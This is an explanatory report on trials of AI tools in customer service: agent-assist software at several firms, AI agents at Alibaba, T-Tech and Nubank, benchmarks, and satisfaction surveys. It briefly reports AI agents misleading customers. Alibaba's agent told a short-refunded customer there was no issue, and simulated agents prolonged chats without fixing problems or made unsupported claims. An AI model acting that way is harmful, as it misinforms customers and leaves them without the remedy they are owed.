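The method assumes that having the assistant on screen has no effect unless representatives use its suggestions. Ni and colleagues tested this on the people who never used a suggestion and found no significant difference in their results. Even so, the larger figures describe only the sort of use that access encouraged, so they do not show what would happen if a manager ordered sceptics to use the assistant. The 0.042 is the more relevant figure for a company deciding whether to buy the software, because its staff will ignore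 many suggestions too. The 0.184 is a guide to what the company might gain if staff used the assistant more.

When staff used the assistant, they replied 5.5% faster over the whole chat. They were also faster in the closing stage, even though the software offered little help by then. Their customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often answered with a brief "yes" or "thanks". Representatives spent the same amount of time typing.

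Ratings rose without a fall in repeat contacts because Alibaba's procedures, which set out the remedies a representative may offer, stayed the same throughout the trial. Working faster and communicating more clearly does not give a representative the authority to approve a refund.

A longer trial at another company found the same limit. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School followed 138 representatives through more than 250,000 conversations, and the company randomly chose the date when each representative began receiving AI-suggested replies. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, staff with suggestions replied 22% faster, sent more messages and showed more empathy in them. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably happier when the representative had help working out why and offering an alternative,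 but the suggestions barely improved the mood of customers with repeat complaints, often about deliveries that kept going wrong.

Very quick replies could backfire when a person took over from a chatbot that had just failed a customer. Some customers thought they were still talking to the bot, and a longer pause improved their mood. The institute also concludes that companies should not replace their staff, but the trial can't support that because it compared people who had suggestions with people who did not.

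According to the appendices to *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the paper's data run from December 2020 to November 2021, and the developer did not update its model during that time.

### Who gains

At the software firm, the assistant helped the least skilled staff most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked staff on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction, and the bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour with the assistant. Less skilled and newer staff as a whole gained about 30%. The most skilled fifth resolved no more issues an hour than before. They handled slightly more chats, but solved a slightly smaller share of them and received slightly lower satisfaction scores. The researchers suspect that the suggestions distracted them, or led them to send adequate answers where they would once have written better ones.

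Zhang and Narayandas similarly found that suggestions cut reply times most for newer staff, and they estimated that a complete beginner would reply 70% faster. When they split the staff at the midpoint, about 190 days in the job, customers' mood improved clearly only for the newer group.

Alibaba's results look more dramatic. Ni and colleagues sorted staff into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. With access to the assistant, the bottom fifth's ratings rose by 0.81 points, and the top fifth's fell by 0.28. The top fifth's customers also came back about the same problem slightly more often, by 0.9 percentage points. The bottom fifth's chats became 5.7% shorter, while the top fifth's did not get shorter. The top fifth still had much better ratings than the bottom fifth at the end of the trial.

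Part of that swing is probably regression to the mean. The average representative had fewer than 40 rated chats in the four weeks used for sorting, and individual ratings varied so much that luck alone could shift someone's average by about 0.3 points. Some people would have landed in the bottom group after an unlucky month and recovered without help, while some at the top would have slipped back.

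Comparing each group with its own control group would remove the problem, since the effects of luck would fade equally in both. But the paper's regression applies one set of day-by-day adjustments to all five groups, which would not remove a drift in only one of them. The estimated gain of 0.81 for the bottom fifth is about as large as the entire rise in that group's ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. Part of the gain is therefore probably recovery that would have happened anyway, and part of the top group's fall may likewise be a decline that would have happened anyway. The direction of the results is easier to believe than their size, because the software firm's best staff also lost a little quality.

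Ni and colleagues examined why good representatives might do worse with an AI assistant. Representatives on Taobao have nearly three chats open on average, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer. Their replies became 9% slower overall, mostly after the opening stage, and more customers came back within ten minutes. The researchers think using the assistant made top performers more likely to switch between chats, which delayed their replies. They found little support for the other explanations they tested, such as worse suggestions, harder problems or more chats per person. They describe their evidence as consistent with disrupted work but do not claim it is proof.

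Telemarketing produced the opposite result for skill. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *When and how artificial intelligence augments employee creativity*, tested software that opened sales calls by following a script, then passed interested customers to a person. The software spoke to customers and drafted nothing for the representative, so it was not an assistant in the usual sense. The system is also old, as the team was already presenting results in June 2021 under the title *AI Assistance, Employee Creativity, and Job Performance*.

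In the experiment, 3,144 potential credit-card customers were randomly assigned to teams of this kind or to all-human teams. According to a summary by the Translational Research Center (2025) at Temple University, where Luo teaches, representatives who worked with the software answered 2.33 times as many questions that fell outside its training, and sales nearly doubled. The more skilled representatives gained most. In interviews, they said they felt freer and had higher morale, while less skilled colleagues struggled with a stream of difficult questions and often felt stressed. Only 40 representatives took part, so the comparison by skill level rests on small groups.

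The kind of help the software gives would explain the difference. An assistant that suggests answers gives beginners knowledge that experts already have. Software that handles the routine part of the call leaves people with the hard part, where experience counts. A company may well use both kinds, and its newest staff could then get help with difficult problems but lose the easy calls they used to learn from. In the wider research, the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that beginners usually gain most on simple tasks, sometimes because they paste in the software's answer unchanged, but that studies of complex tasks disagree about who benefits.

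### What the assistant adds to the work

A representative with an AI assistant has to read its suggestion, judge it and sometimes correct it before writing to the customer. Qin and colleagues spent a week at the power company's call centre and interviewed 13 representatives, who described this extra work. The representatives liked the live transcript, especially when callers recited addresses or identity numbers quickly. One used it to finish a call after his headset stopped playing the customer's voice.

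The assistant's transcript split phone numbers into pieces, so staff had to type them in by hand. It worked badly with strong accents and Cantonese, and in calls of more than half an hour it could stop after 10 or 15 minutes. The feature that flagged upset callers seemed to rely on how loudly they spoke, so most staff ignored it.

The forms caused the most trouble. The assistant wrote long descriptions where the company wanted a short entry in its own standard terms, and staff had to cut them down. One representative, comparing this with typing the entry, said, "By the time I finish editing, I might've done it faster." The assistant also used the address it recognized in the call to choose which power-supply unit would get the job, so an uncorrected mistake could send the job to the wrong team.

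Qin and colleagues group these problems into the effort of learning the system's weaknesses, the effort of making its output follow company rules, and the frustration of dealing with clutter under pressure. The study covered thirteen people at one centre, so it can show that such burdens exist but not how common they are. Three of the researchers, including Qin, work for the power company, which may have made the staff more guarded.

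Representatives can also check suggestions too lightly. At Alibaba, those who used a suggestion usually sent it unchanged. Ni and colleagues compared the problem the software identified with the one the representative recorded at the end of the chat. The bottom fifth of staff used 40% of suggestions when the two matched and 37% when they did not, while the top fifth used 20% and 16%. The comparison relied on keywords and counted some vague suggestions as mismatches, but the small gaps suggest that leaving the decision to a person is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

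Staff at Alibaba still mostly welcomed the software. Five months after the trial, Alibaba surveyed 834 of the representatives who had used it, and 78% of low performers and 68% of high performers agreed that it made them faster. Two-thirds said they tended to follow its suggestions at peak hours or under a heavy workload. In the trial records, however, staff used suggestions slightly less often when they had more chats open.

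Whether an assistant improves the job overall seems to depend on what other work representatives do. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a study at a meal-delivery company, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI improved how representatives felt if they worked only on chat. Those who also worked on other channels felt worse, apparently because work without the assistant now seemed harder by comparison. This problem would be common in centres where the same people answer phones and messages.

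At the software firm, bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of take-home pay, and managers thought that faster staff might have earned more. They also said that companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. If that happened, representatives would be working faster for the same pay. Call-centre workers surveyed by the Communications Workers of America in 2023 made a similar complaint, saying that AI tools had sped up their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data on customer mood and attrition suggest that the software firm's staff were not suffering in the early months, but the data do not cover targets or pay.

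The assistant may also leave its later versions with fewer good answers to learn from if the best staff stop working out better ones. The software firm's developer trained it on those staff's conversations, and over time they followed its suggestions more often, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign of this decline during their study, which covered only a few months of use, and suggest that companies might pay people for contributing good examples.

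### Why one trial found 15% and another 1%

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that most field experiments with generative AI, in customer service and elsewhere, have found productivity gains of 15% to 30%. Alibaba's 1.1% is far below that range, even though its staff were new and new staff gained most at the software firm. The two trials differ in several ways.

| | Software firm, 2020–21 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Taobao, early 2024 (Ni and colleagues) |
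|---|---|---|
| Average chat without the assistant | 43 minutes | just under 8 minutes |
| Chats open at once | about 1.7 | about 2.7 |
| Change in chat length | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
| Change in number of chats | 15% more an hour | no clear rise per day |
| Problems solved | no clear change | repeat contacts unchanged |
| Customers' scores | no change | up 0.042 points out of five |

Part of the gap comes from what each team measured. The 15% figure is for issues resolved per hour, and the 1.1% figure is for chat length. For chat length alone, the figures are 8.5% and 1.1%. On Taobao, a matching program assigns chats to representatives, and it treated both groups the same way. A representative who finished early would not necessarily receive another customer, so the trial could not easily detect higher output.

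Most of the remaining difference comes from what happens during the chat. The software firm's representatives spent much of their 40-minute chats working out the fault, and an assistant that can draw on thousands of past cases can help most with that. It saved the most time, about 14%, on moderately unusual problems, and 10% on the most common ones, which staff already knew how to solve. On Taobao, identifying the problem took only 36 seconds, so an assistant that did it instantly would have shortened the chat by less than 8%. Waiting for the customer to answer took up more than half of the chat, and the assistant did not significantly change that. Representatives also sometimes had to wait for a seller or another system to approve a solution.

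Alibaba's staff without the new software were also better equipped. They could already see the customer's order history and search a library of ready-made replies and procedures, so the assistant added less.

Take-up explains only part of the difference between the two firms' results. The software firm's representatives followed 38% of suggestions on average, and Alibaba's used a suggestion in about a fifth of their chats, so the two rates are not directly comparable. At the software firm, representatives who initially followed the fewest suggestions gained 10%, and those who initially followed the most gained close to 25%. This comparison was not randomized, and keen users may differ in other ways. Even with full use, Alibaba's saving would be only 4.1% of chat length by the trial's estimate, less than half of the 8.5%.

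A company could therefore expect a larger gain where contacts are long, problems are varied and staff are new, provided that each new customer goes to the first representative who is free. It should expect little gain where chats are short and follow fixed rules. Even the five seconds saved on each Taobao chat may have freed little labour, because staff had other chats open and spent as long typing as before.

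None of these trials tested a recent model. The newest assistant, Alibaba's, was almost three years old by December 2026, although Ni and colleagues revised their paper in November 2026. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its staff the day after the trial ended. The comparison therefore covers only four weeks, and use was still growing at the end. By August 2024, Alibaba was testing an AI agent that talked to customers itself, in the trial that Wang and colleagues analysed.

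Newer models should make fewer mistakes, which were a common complaint. About half of the 35 top-ranked Alibaba staff who left a written comment in the survey raised the accuracy of the suggestions. More accurate suggestions would give experienced staff more reason to use an assistant and less to correct. Better speech recognition would also solve many of the problems at the power company, such as difficulty with Cantonese callers and broken-up phone numbers. Even with a better assistant, representatives would still have to wait for customers to reply and could not approve refunds that the rules forbid.

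## What changes when AI answers the customer

An AI agent talks to customers directly, so its effect depends on which contacts the company lets it attempt, how many it finishes and how well staff handle the rest. In Alibaba's August 2024 trial, which covers all three, the software finished only about 2% of chats without a person. In 2026 an agent at T-Tech, a technology company, closed 81% of conversations on the one subject it covers, although about 40% led to another contact within five days.

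### How an AI agent handles a contact

Wang and colleagues reproduce a chat from Alibaba's Taobao site in which a customer had paid 653 for an order and received a refund of only 598. The AI agent asked about the problem, and the customer sent a screenshot of the refund. The agent replied that the payment had gone through and there was no issue. The customer asked where the money was. A worker took over, found a service fee that the customer had left out of the refund request, and arranged to return it.

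Before that handover, Alibaba's system checked whether the chat concerned a standard problem the agent could settle. The agent used the order and earlier chats to identify the problem, asked questions to clarify it, and proposed a remedy from Alibaba's written procedures. Meanwhile, one program checked the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and another checked for a change of subject that took the chat beyond the standard problems. Either program could pass the chat to the worker responsible for it, who could also step in unprompted.

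Companies differ in what they let an AI agent do between messages. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, lets its agents act on a customer's account. The model calls a tool, such as a delivery lookup, reads the result, and then calls another tool, asks a question or replies. When a bank card is missing, it follows written steps to retrieve the delivery data, ask questions that suit the type of address, and offer a new card if that fails. The model may repeat a request after an error, which could send a customer two cards, so the bank makes every action safe to repeat.

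T-Tech's agent has narrower powers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it answers questions about bonuses for customers who recruit a friend. It can read the scheme's rules and a customer's applications but cannot change anything, so it can explain when a bonus is due, but only a person can sort out a missing one.

### Why containment overstates resolution

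If the Taobao customer had closed the chat after reading that there was no issue with the refund, the chat would have counted as contained because no person had joined it, even though the customer would still have been 55 short.

T-Tech's figures show how large the gap between containment and resolution can be. For eight days the company randomly assigned customers to its new agent or its older scripted bot. The share of conversations that closed without a person was 80.8% with the agent and 63.3% with the bot. Because a closed conversation is not necessarily a resolved one, Stoianov and colleagues also measured repeat contacts. The repeat-contact rate within five days was 39.8% with the agent and 42.7% with the bot.

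Based on these two rates, the agent resolved an estimated 41% to 60% of conversations by itself. Of every 100 conversations, 81 close without a person and 40 lead to another contact. If all 40 returning customers were ones the software dealt with, it gave 41 people a lasting answer. If all 19 customers who reached a person came back, only 21 of the software's customers returned, and it gave 60 people a lasting answer. The true figure could be higher, because some customers return with a new question, or lower, because others give up and don't return.

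The new agent looks like an improvement over the bot. Customers came back less often, and they asked for a person about as often as before (11.7% of conversations, compared with 11.8%). Expert assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's conversations and 25.9% of the bot's. Satisfaction scores were slightly lower with the agent, but the difference could be due to chance.

Containment is even less informative when it is loosely defined. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) report that another T-Tech system completed 45% of support sessions without an operator. Their count includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying until a time limit passed, and a later message from that customer starts a new session. Someone who goes to look for a document and writes again the next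 morning could therefore count as two automated sessions. Blind reviewers found the system's work no less correct than that of staff, so the problem is more with the count than with the service.

The software's offers to connect customers with a person can also be a misleading guide to how often customers reach one. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live test in March 2026 in which a new version of an assistant made such offers in 2.49% of its replies, down from 9.56%. The rate at which customers reached a person fell only slightly, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

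Nubank measures the self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers complete with the agent without asking for human support. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise its satisfaction score by lowering this rate, for example by sending frustrated customers and hard cases straight to staff. A company that hands customers over late may raise its self-service rate but lower satisfaction, so each number is hard to interpret without the other.

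### Alibaba's trial

Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats from the 647 workers in the trial. Alibaba had picked 302 of these workers at random to supervise the AI agent alongside their own chats. Of all the chats, 5.8% were eligible for the agent. Payments were the subject of just over half of the eligible chats that the agent took, but only about 7% of chats overall.

Eligible chats were 16.8% shorter for the supervising workers, and customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days was 2.3 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance. When the researchers analyzed the data by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large change in repeat contacts than against a small increase.

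On the other 94.2% of chats, which people handled in both groups, the supervising workers did slightly better than their colleagues, with ratings 0.091 points higher and chats 1.8% shorter. The researchers think that the agent freed some of the workers' attention. Workers with an agent left these chats for other work less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one, against an average of 213 seconds. Pay may be another reason. Alibaba applied a quality bonus to these chats but paid for chats eligible for the agent by number alone, so supervisors had an incentive to put their effort where ratings affected their earnings.

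This side effect seems to account for most of the time saved. Saving 16.8% on 5.8% of chats shortens the average chat by about 1%, while saving 1.8% on the rest shortens it by about 1.7%. Across all chats, Wang and colleagues estimate a 3.2% fall in average chat time, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

### Four ways for a chat to end

Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone. They matched the chats on factors including the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance. They sorted the agent's chats by how each one ended.

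| How the chat ended | Share of the agent's chats | Length, against a person alone | Rating (out of five) | Repeat contacts within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handover | 35.0% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | no clear change |
| Monitor found a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Monitor found frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |
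| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) |

The paper reports changes in chat length of 64.6%, 19.1%, 40.8% and 9.5%. These figures are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes only when they are small. A fall of 0.646 in the logarithm multiplies the length by about 0.52, so the chat is 48% shorter. The 16.8% for eligible chats as a whole likewise becomes 15.5%.

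The AI agent finished about 2% of all chats without a person taking over, since 5.8% of chats were eligible and 35% of those had no handover. Even in those chats, a named worker was responsible for watching.

Those chats also explain most of the fall in ratings, about 0.30 of roughly 0.45 points when each ending is weighted by how common it was. Their customers returned no more often than customers served by people, so Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the software communicated. An earlier Alibaba trial of an assistant fits that reading, since Ni and colleagues found that ratings rose slightly when a person kept control of the conversation. Chats that annoyed customers but didn't lead them to return would appear as successes in a containment report.

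When the monitor passed on a request that the AI agent couldn't handle, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had served them from the start. The agent saved workers little time in these chats, because the chats were longer overall and workers still conducted 65% of the exchanges. These handovers were the most common outcome.

The four comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because Alibaba assigned workers at random but could not randomly assign which chats ended in frustration. The matched chats began with equally calm customers who may have stayed calm throughout, and some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a person too. The 0.93-point loss is therefore probably an overestimate. For chats with no handover, the bias favors the AI because they include the ones that went smoothly. Their time saving is probably overestimated, and their lower ratings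 are more striking.

### When to hand over

Handovers caused by customer frustration came late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened. Technical handovers and those that workers started themselves came much earlier. Workers who took over a frustrated customer sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and took slightly longer to reply. An AI model rated 44% of their messages as proactive, for example explaining or following up without being asked, compared with 57% after a technical handover.

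Wang and colleagues suggest that workers made less effort because the customer seemed beyond winning back. The evidence is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, because a difference of one message is small and a worker who joins near the end of a conversation may have less left to say. Outcomes were better when workers stepped in unprompted, which suggests that acting early helps, but the workers may have picked the chats they thought they could save.

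Companies have a financial reason to delay transferring customers from a chatbot to a worker. In the mathematical model in *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so it makes every attempt its developer has programmed before it transfers the customer. It can make only a cold transfer, in which nobody introduces the customer or explains the problem to the worker. Alibaba's results suggest that each failed attempt leaves the customer with less patience for the worker. Gupta and colleagues recommend passing on the full conversation, which spares the customer from repeating the problem but cannot undo the annoyance of the failed attempts.

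Earlier handovers require detecting unhappy customers earlier, but many show few signs of being unhappy. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) examines 70,000 support conversations, of which software classed 28,276 as neutral in tone. In that group, satisfied customers gave an average rating of 4.3, while dissatisfied customers with an identifiable problem gave 3.3, although their messages sounded equally calm. A monitor that detects only angry words would miss these dissatisfied customers.

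A long, polite conversation does not mean the customer's problem is being solved. In the simulated complaints of *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), some agents kept customers talking for many turns without dealing with what had gone wrong. A monitor that checks whether the remedy was carried out might therefore catch more failures than one that tracks only the customer's mood.

### The older experiment with voice

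On phone calls, the software must also recognise speech. In *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied a large telecoms company that replaced its key-press phone menu with software that callers could talk to. The system dates from 2020 or earlier, before companies used large language models in this way.

Complaints fell and stayed lower. At first, callers spent longer with the machine and more of them asked for a person, but both effects were temporary. For simple requests, complaints fell among both experienced and inexperienced callers, but for complex requests, callers had to learn how to use the system before they complained less. Older customers, women and people who had used the old menu a lot benefited more than others. Complaints and requests for a person both rose when the software misheard a caller.

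The team's 2020 working paper, *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, reports no significant rise in customers' demand for a human agent. The two versions may be consistent, because a short-lived rise can disappear in an average over a longer period.

These callers had moved from one machine to another, while Taobao's AI agent took over chats that people would otherwise have handled. This difference helps explain why the callers complained less and Taobao's customers gave lower ratings. T-Tech's trial resembles the phone study in that its agent also replaced a bot.

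Some researchers still have modest expectations for voice agents. For the simulator they built in November 2026, Siddiqui and Perera assumed that a voice agent would handle between 14% and 36% of calls without a human agent, a range they took from a 2024 customer survey by the research firm Gartner. They also note that in August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped a plan to replace 45 staff with a voice bot, a month after announcing it.

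### What AI agents resolve in 2026

Benchmarks test every model on the same simulated customers, so they are useful for comparing software. τ-bench, from 2024, is the best known in customer service. In each task, a simulated customer has a goal, such as getting an earlier flight, and the agent has company policies, tools and a database of bookings or orders. Typical failures include giving wrong information, violating policies and leaving transactions unfinished, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

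One success on such a task is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a centre that answers the same question thousands of times. *DuplexWorld* (2026) explains that the benchmark therefore also measures the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten, with failures falling at random, would succeed in all eight of eight attempts only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A 2025 extension added telecoms support, in which the customer has to check or change settings on a phone. Success rates dropped by 18 to 25 percentage points when the agent had to guide the customer instead of doing everything itself.

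τ-bench scores need careful interpretation. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the test for Japanese, reports that some of the original tasks have no solution and that the original method of combining results makes some models look better than they are.

Recent models handle simple requests dependably. In one case from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a customer reports that the company removed a service from her plan by mistake, and the agent must look up the account, confirm the error and restore the service. Of 20 models, 19 did so in all three attempts. When the simulated customer also wanted to know why the error had happened, all 20 restored the service, but the records available to the agent showed no cause, so a more capable model could not have explained it either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that its system confirmed only the error.

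Unsupported statements are harder to measure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used AI judges to check 19,390 replies in simulated business tasks and found that 6.3% lacked support in the evidence. The rate ranged from 0.39% for Qwen3.6-27B, a model that companies can run themselves, to 23.88% for GPT-5.2. In T-Tech's own test, judges faulted 68.6% of the answers that the same Qwen model wrote before T-Tech trained it, but that test used conversations that T-Tech's old bot had failed to handle and also counted broken service rules as faults. A company cannot assume that an error rate from one test will hold for its own customers.

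Live trials are better evidence for what customers experience, though companies run most of them on their own products.

| System | What counted | Share without a person | Evidence on whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao, August 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Eligible chats with no handover | 35%, or about 2% of all chats | Repeat contacts similar to those with staff |
| T-Tech support procedures, published April 2026 (Borovkov and colleagues) | Sessions with no operator, including those where the customer went silent | 45% | Reviewers found the work as correct as with staff |
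| T-Tech referral questions, published November 2026 (Stoianov and colleagues) | Conversations closed with no operator | 80.8% | 39.8% repeat contact within five days |

After T-Tech introduced its referral agent more widely, the share of requests closed without a person rose to between 84% and 88% over four weeks. Assessors recorded at least one error in 12% of the 13,615 consultations they reviewed. The mix of requests may have differed from the trial's, so the increase does not prove that the agent improved.

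Nubank has published the size of improvements in its AI customer service, but not the absolute figures. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) report that changing the model behind the bank's card agent raised its self-service rate by 8.82 points, to the highest level the bank had seen, with no significant change in satisfaction. Gupta and colleagues found that customers' scores for four of the bank's five AI agents were within about ten points of their scores for expert staff, with a larger gap for debt management. This comparison probably favours the software, because staff take the cases it passes on, including customers it has already frustrated.

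Companies' headline figures, such as Heathrow Airport's 90%, are often higher. To compare them with T-Tech's, readers need to know which enquiries the software received and how many customers came back. The same applies to forecasts. In March 2025 Gartner predicted that AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person by 2029, a forecast cited in *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents. T-Tech has already passed 80% on one subject if closing a conversation counts as resolving an issue, but is well short if the customer must also not come back.

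### What the low share from 2024 still shows

Alibaba's agent finished 2% of chats because 5.8% were eligible and it finished 35% of those. The 35% reflects the software of 2024, and T-Tech's 81% suggests that agents can now do much better on a well-defined subject. The 5.8% reflects Alibaba's choice to let the agent, which it had developed only three months earlier, attempt a small set of standard problems.

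T-Tech's 81% is therefore comparable to the 35%, not the 2%. Stoianov and colleagues do not say what share of the company's contacts concern referrals, so a high rate on that subject may have only a small effect on the whole centre. An agent that finishes 80% of the contacts it is allowed to attempt would finish 16% of all contacts if it were allowed to attempt a fifth of them, and 48% if it were allowed three-fifths.

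Better models will not by themselves make every contact eligible for automation. Stoianov and colleagues broke 2,760 replies by T-Tech's staff into 8,680 factual claims and checked each against the rules and records that the AI agent could see. Those sources fully supported 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unsupported claim or question. About half of the unsupported claims depended on customer records that were missing or incomplete in the agent's sources, so the agent could not have made many of those claims honestly, however capable its model.

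A separate nine-day trial supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed 85.2% of conversations, and the much more specialised model that T-Tech had trained for the purpose closed 84.4%. A third version, which T-Tech had trained to follow staff templates, did better on tests of style but closed only 78.6%. Because two quite different models did almost equally well, closing many of the remaining conversations probably depends on access to records and permission to act, which a company has to arrange for each kind of request.

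It is less clear whether Alibaba's findings on handovers are out of date. Newer agents should get fewer requests they cannot handle, and better writing may have reduced the drop in ratings when no person joins the chat. But T-Tech's referral trial and Nubank's trials compared new software with older software. Alibaba's trial compared an AI agent with people and followed customers afterwards, so it remains the better guide to what customers gain or lose when software replaces a person.

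## Whether customers are served better overall

Each trial at Alibaba and T-Tech followed one company's customers for a few days or weeks. National satisfaction surveys cover hundreds of companies over many years. As AI agents spread between 2024 and mid-2026, these surveys showed satisfaction falling in the United States and rising in Britain. Surveys limited to customers' contact with a company are more relevant, but their results are also mixed.

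### Two national indices

The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which dates from 1994, scores satisfaction from 0 to 100 using about 200,000 interviews a year covering more than 400 companies and federal services. ACSI's *Economic Alarm Bells are Blasting* (2026) gives a national score of 76.1 for the second quarter of 2026, down from 76.9 a year earlier and from a record 78.0 at the start of 2024. ACSI says only the pandemic brought a sharper decline this century, although its table shows a slightly larger quarterly fall at the end of 2004.

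The longer series gives reason for caution about blaming AI agents for the fall. The score also fell from 76.7 in early 2018 to 73.0 in mid-2022, when hardly any company had an AI agent, and then rose five points in under two years. The latest score is the same as for most of 2015.

Even a large effect of automation would be hard to see in a national customer satisfaction score. Suppose one customer in five contacts a company in a given period, and AI handles a third of those contacts. AI then serves about 7% of customers. If it lowered their satisfaction by five points, the overall score would fall by about 0.3 points, which is less than it often moves in a single quarter. The score also depends on prices and product quality, which affect every customer, including those who never contact the company.

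Claes Fornell, who founded the index, blames concentrated markets for weakening customer satisfaction. He says companies charge more and supply less because their customers find it hard to leave. He doesn't test that explanation against others, and ACSI sells its methods of analysis to companies that want to do better. In ACSI's *Customer Satisfaction Weakens* (2026), he also argues that spending on customer experience has brought "no detectable return". The release puts that spending, which covers far more than automation, at over $100 billion, but describes the figure once as a total since 2013 and once as a yearly sum.

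The British index has moved the other way. The Institute of Customer Service (2026), a membership body, reported a score of 78.3 in July 2026, up one point in a year and the highest since July 2022. Scores rose in all 13 sectors. Two years earlier, the index was at its lowest since 2010, according to The Independent. However, the recovery has almost stopped, with a gain of only 0.1 points in the latest six months.

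More than 15,000 consumers answer the British survey online, and each rates at most one organisation per sector, from those they have dealt with in the previous three months. The Institute of Customer Service combines two rounds of answers in each score, so the July 2026 figure includes opinions from the previous September. A sudden change in service would therefore show up late and look smaller than it was.

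In July 2026, British banks and building societies overtook retailers in the index for the first time since it began in 2008. The institute credits training, technology, competition and the Consumer Duty, a 2023 rule that requires financial firms to pay more attention to how their customers fare. Its chief executive, Jo Causon, adds that many banks combine a good app for routine tasks with well-trained staff for harder ones. These explanations are plausible, but the survey cannot separate the effects of the four changes because they happened together. Automation alone also doesn't easily explain the two countries' opposite trends, since companies in both were adopting similar software.

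Complaints are also hard to interpret, because more complaints do not always mean worse service. ACSI reports that American customers' complaints rose 16% in the first quarter of 2026, to a record. But ACSI's *Citizen Satisfaction With Federal Government Climbs to Highest Score* (2025) reports that the share of people who complained about federal services rose from 15.3% in 2021 to 26.8% in 2025, while their rating of how agencies handled complaints rose from 51 to 70. Overall satisfaction in 2025 was the highest in nearly 20 years. People may complain more when complaining is easy and they get an answer.

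### Ratings of the contact itself

ACSI (2026) found that customers of American phone and internet companies rated call centres higher than they had a year before, but still lower than anything else it asked about.

| Type of company | Call centre, 2025 | Call centre, 2026 | Quality of mobile app, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network operators | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Full-service resellers of mobile service | 70 | 75 | 83 |
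| Fibre internet providers | 72 | 77 | 84 |
| Other internet providers | 67 | 70 | 81 |

The apps are also a form of automation, and customers rate them seven to eleven points above the call centre. The comparison favours the apps because checking a bill in an app is easier than getting a wrong bill corrected. The apps may also lower the call centre's rating by leaving it mostly with customers who have problems.

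The rise in call-centre ratings is good news for these customers, but its cause is unclear. Nearly every other rating in the study rose too, including network speed and how easy bills are to understand. The share of internet customers who complained fell from 27% to 24% at fibre providers and from 26% to 20% at the others. A call centre with fewer angry callers should get better ratings even if it has changed nothing. At fibre providers, the call-centre rating rose more than any other, which may mean service improved, though ACSI does not say what the companies changed.

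In its study of banks, ACSI (2026) states that assistants for staff, virtual assistants and similar AI tools are supporting higher satisfaction in digital channels. Yet the overall score for banks stayed at 80, and the score for the largest regional banks fell 3% to 77. Satisfaction with digital channels could rise without changing the overall score, but a before-and-after survey is poor evidence that AI caused the rise.

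British energy customers offer a better comparison, because the regulator, Ofgem, separates those who contacted their supplier from those who did not. Its *Energy Consumer Satisfaction Survey Findings Report January 2026* (2026) shows that satisfaction with customer service fell from 86% to 81% among customers who had been in contact during the previous three months, and held steady among the rest. The decline therefore seems to come from the contact, or from the problems that led to it, rather than from a general change of mood.

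Ofgem suggests that satisfaction fell because more of these customers rang their supplier, and customers find the phone less easy than other methods. The share who rang rose to 48% after falling since 2023. This shift can probably explain only part of the decline. If callers were 20 points less satisfied than other customers, and their share had risen by ten points, the average would fall by two points, whereas it fell by five. Ofgem does not say why more people rang. They may have first tried a website or a chatbot that did not help, in which case that failure, rather than the phone, lowered their satisfaction.

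### What people prefer and what they would choose

In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that AI would make it harder to reach a person. Few of them could have had much experience with AI agents by then.

In October 2025 Qualtrics, which sells survey software, published a survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general. Much of that gap may reflect the task, since people who ask AI to draft a message can usually use some of the result, while a customer who asks for a refund and doesn't get it may gain nothing. The results would be more informative about automation if Qualtrics had also asked how many people got no benefit from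 calling a representative.

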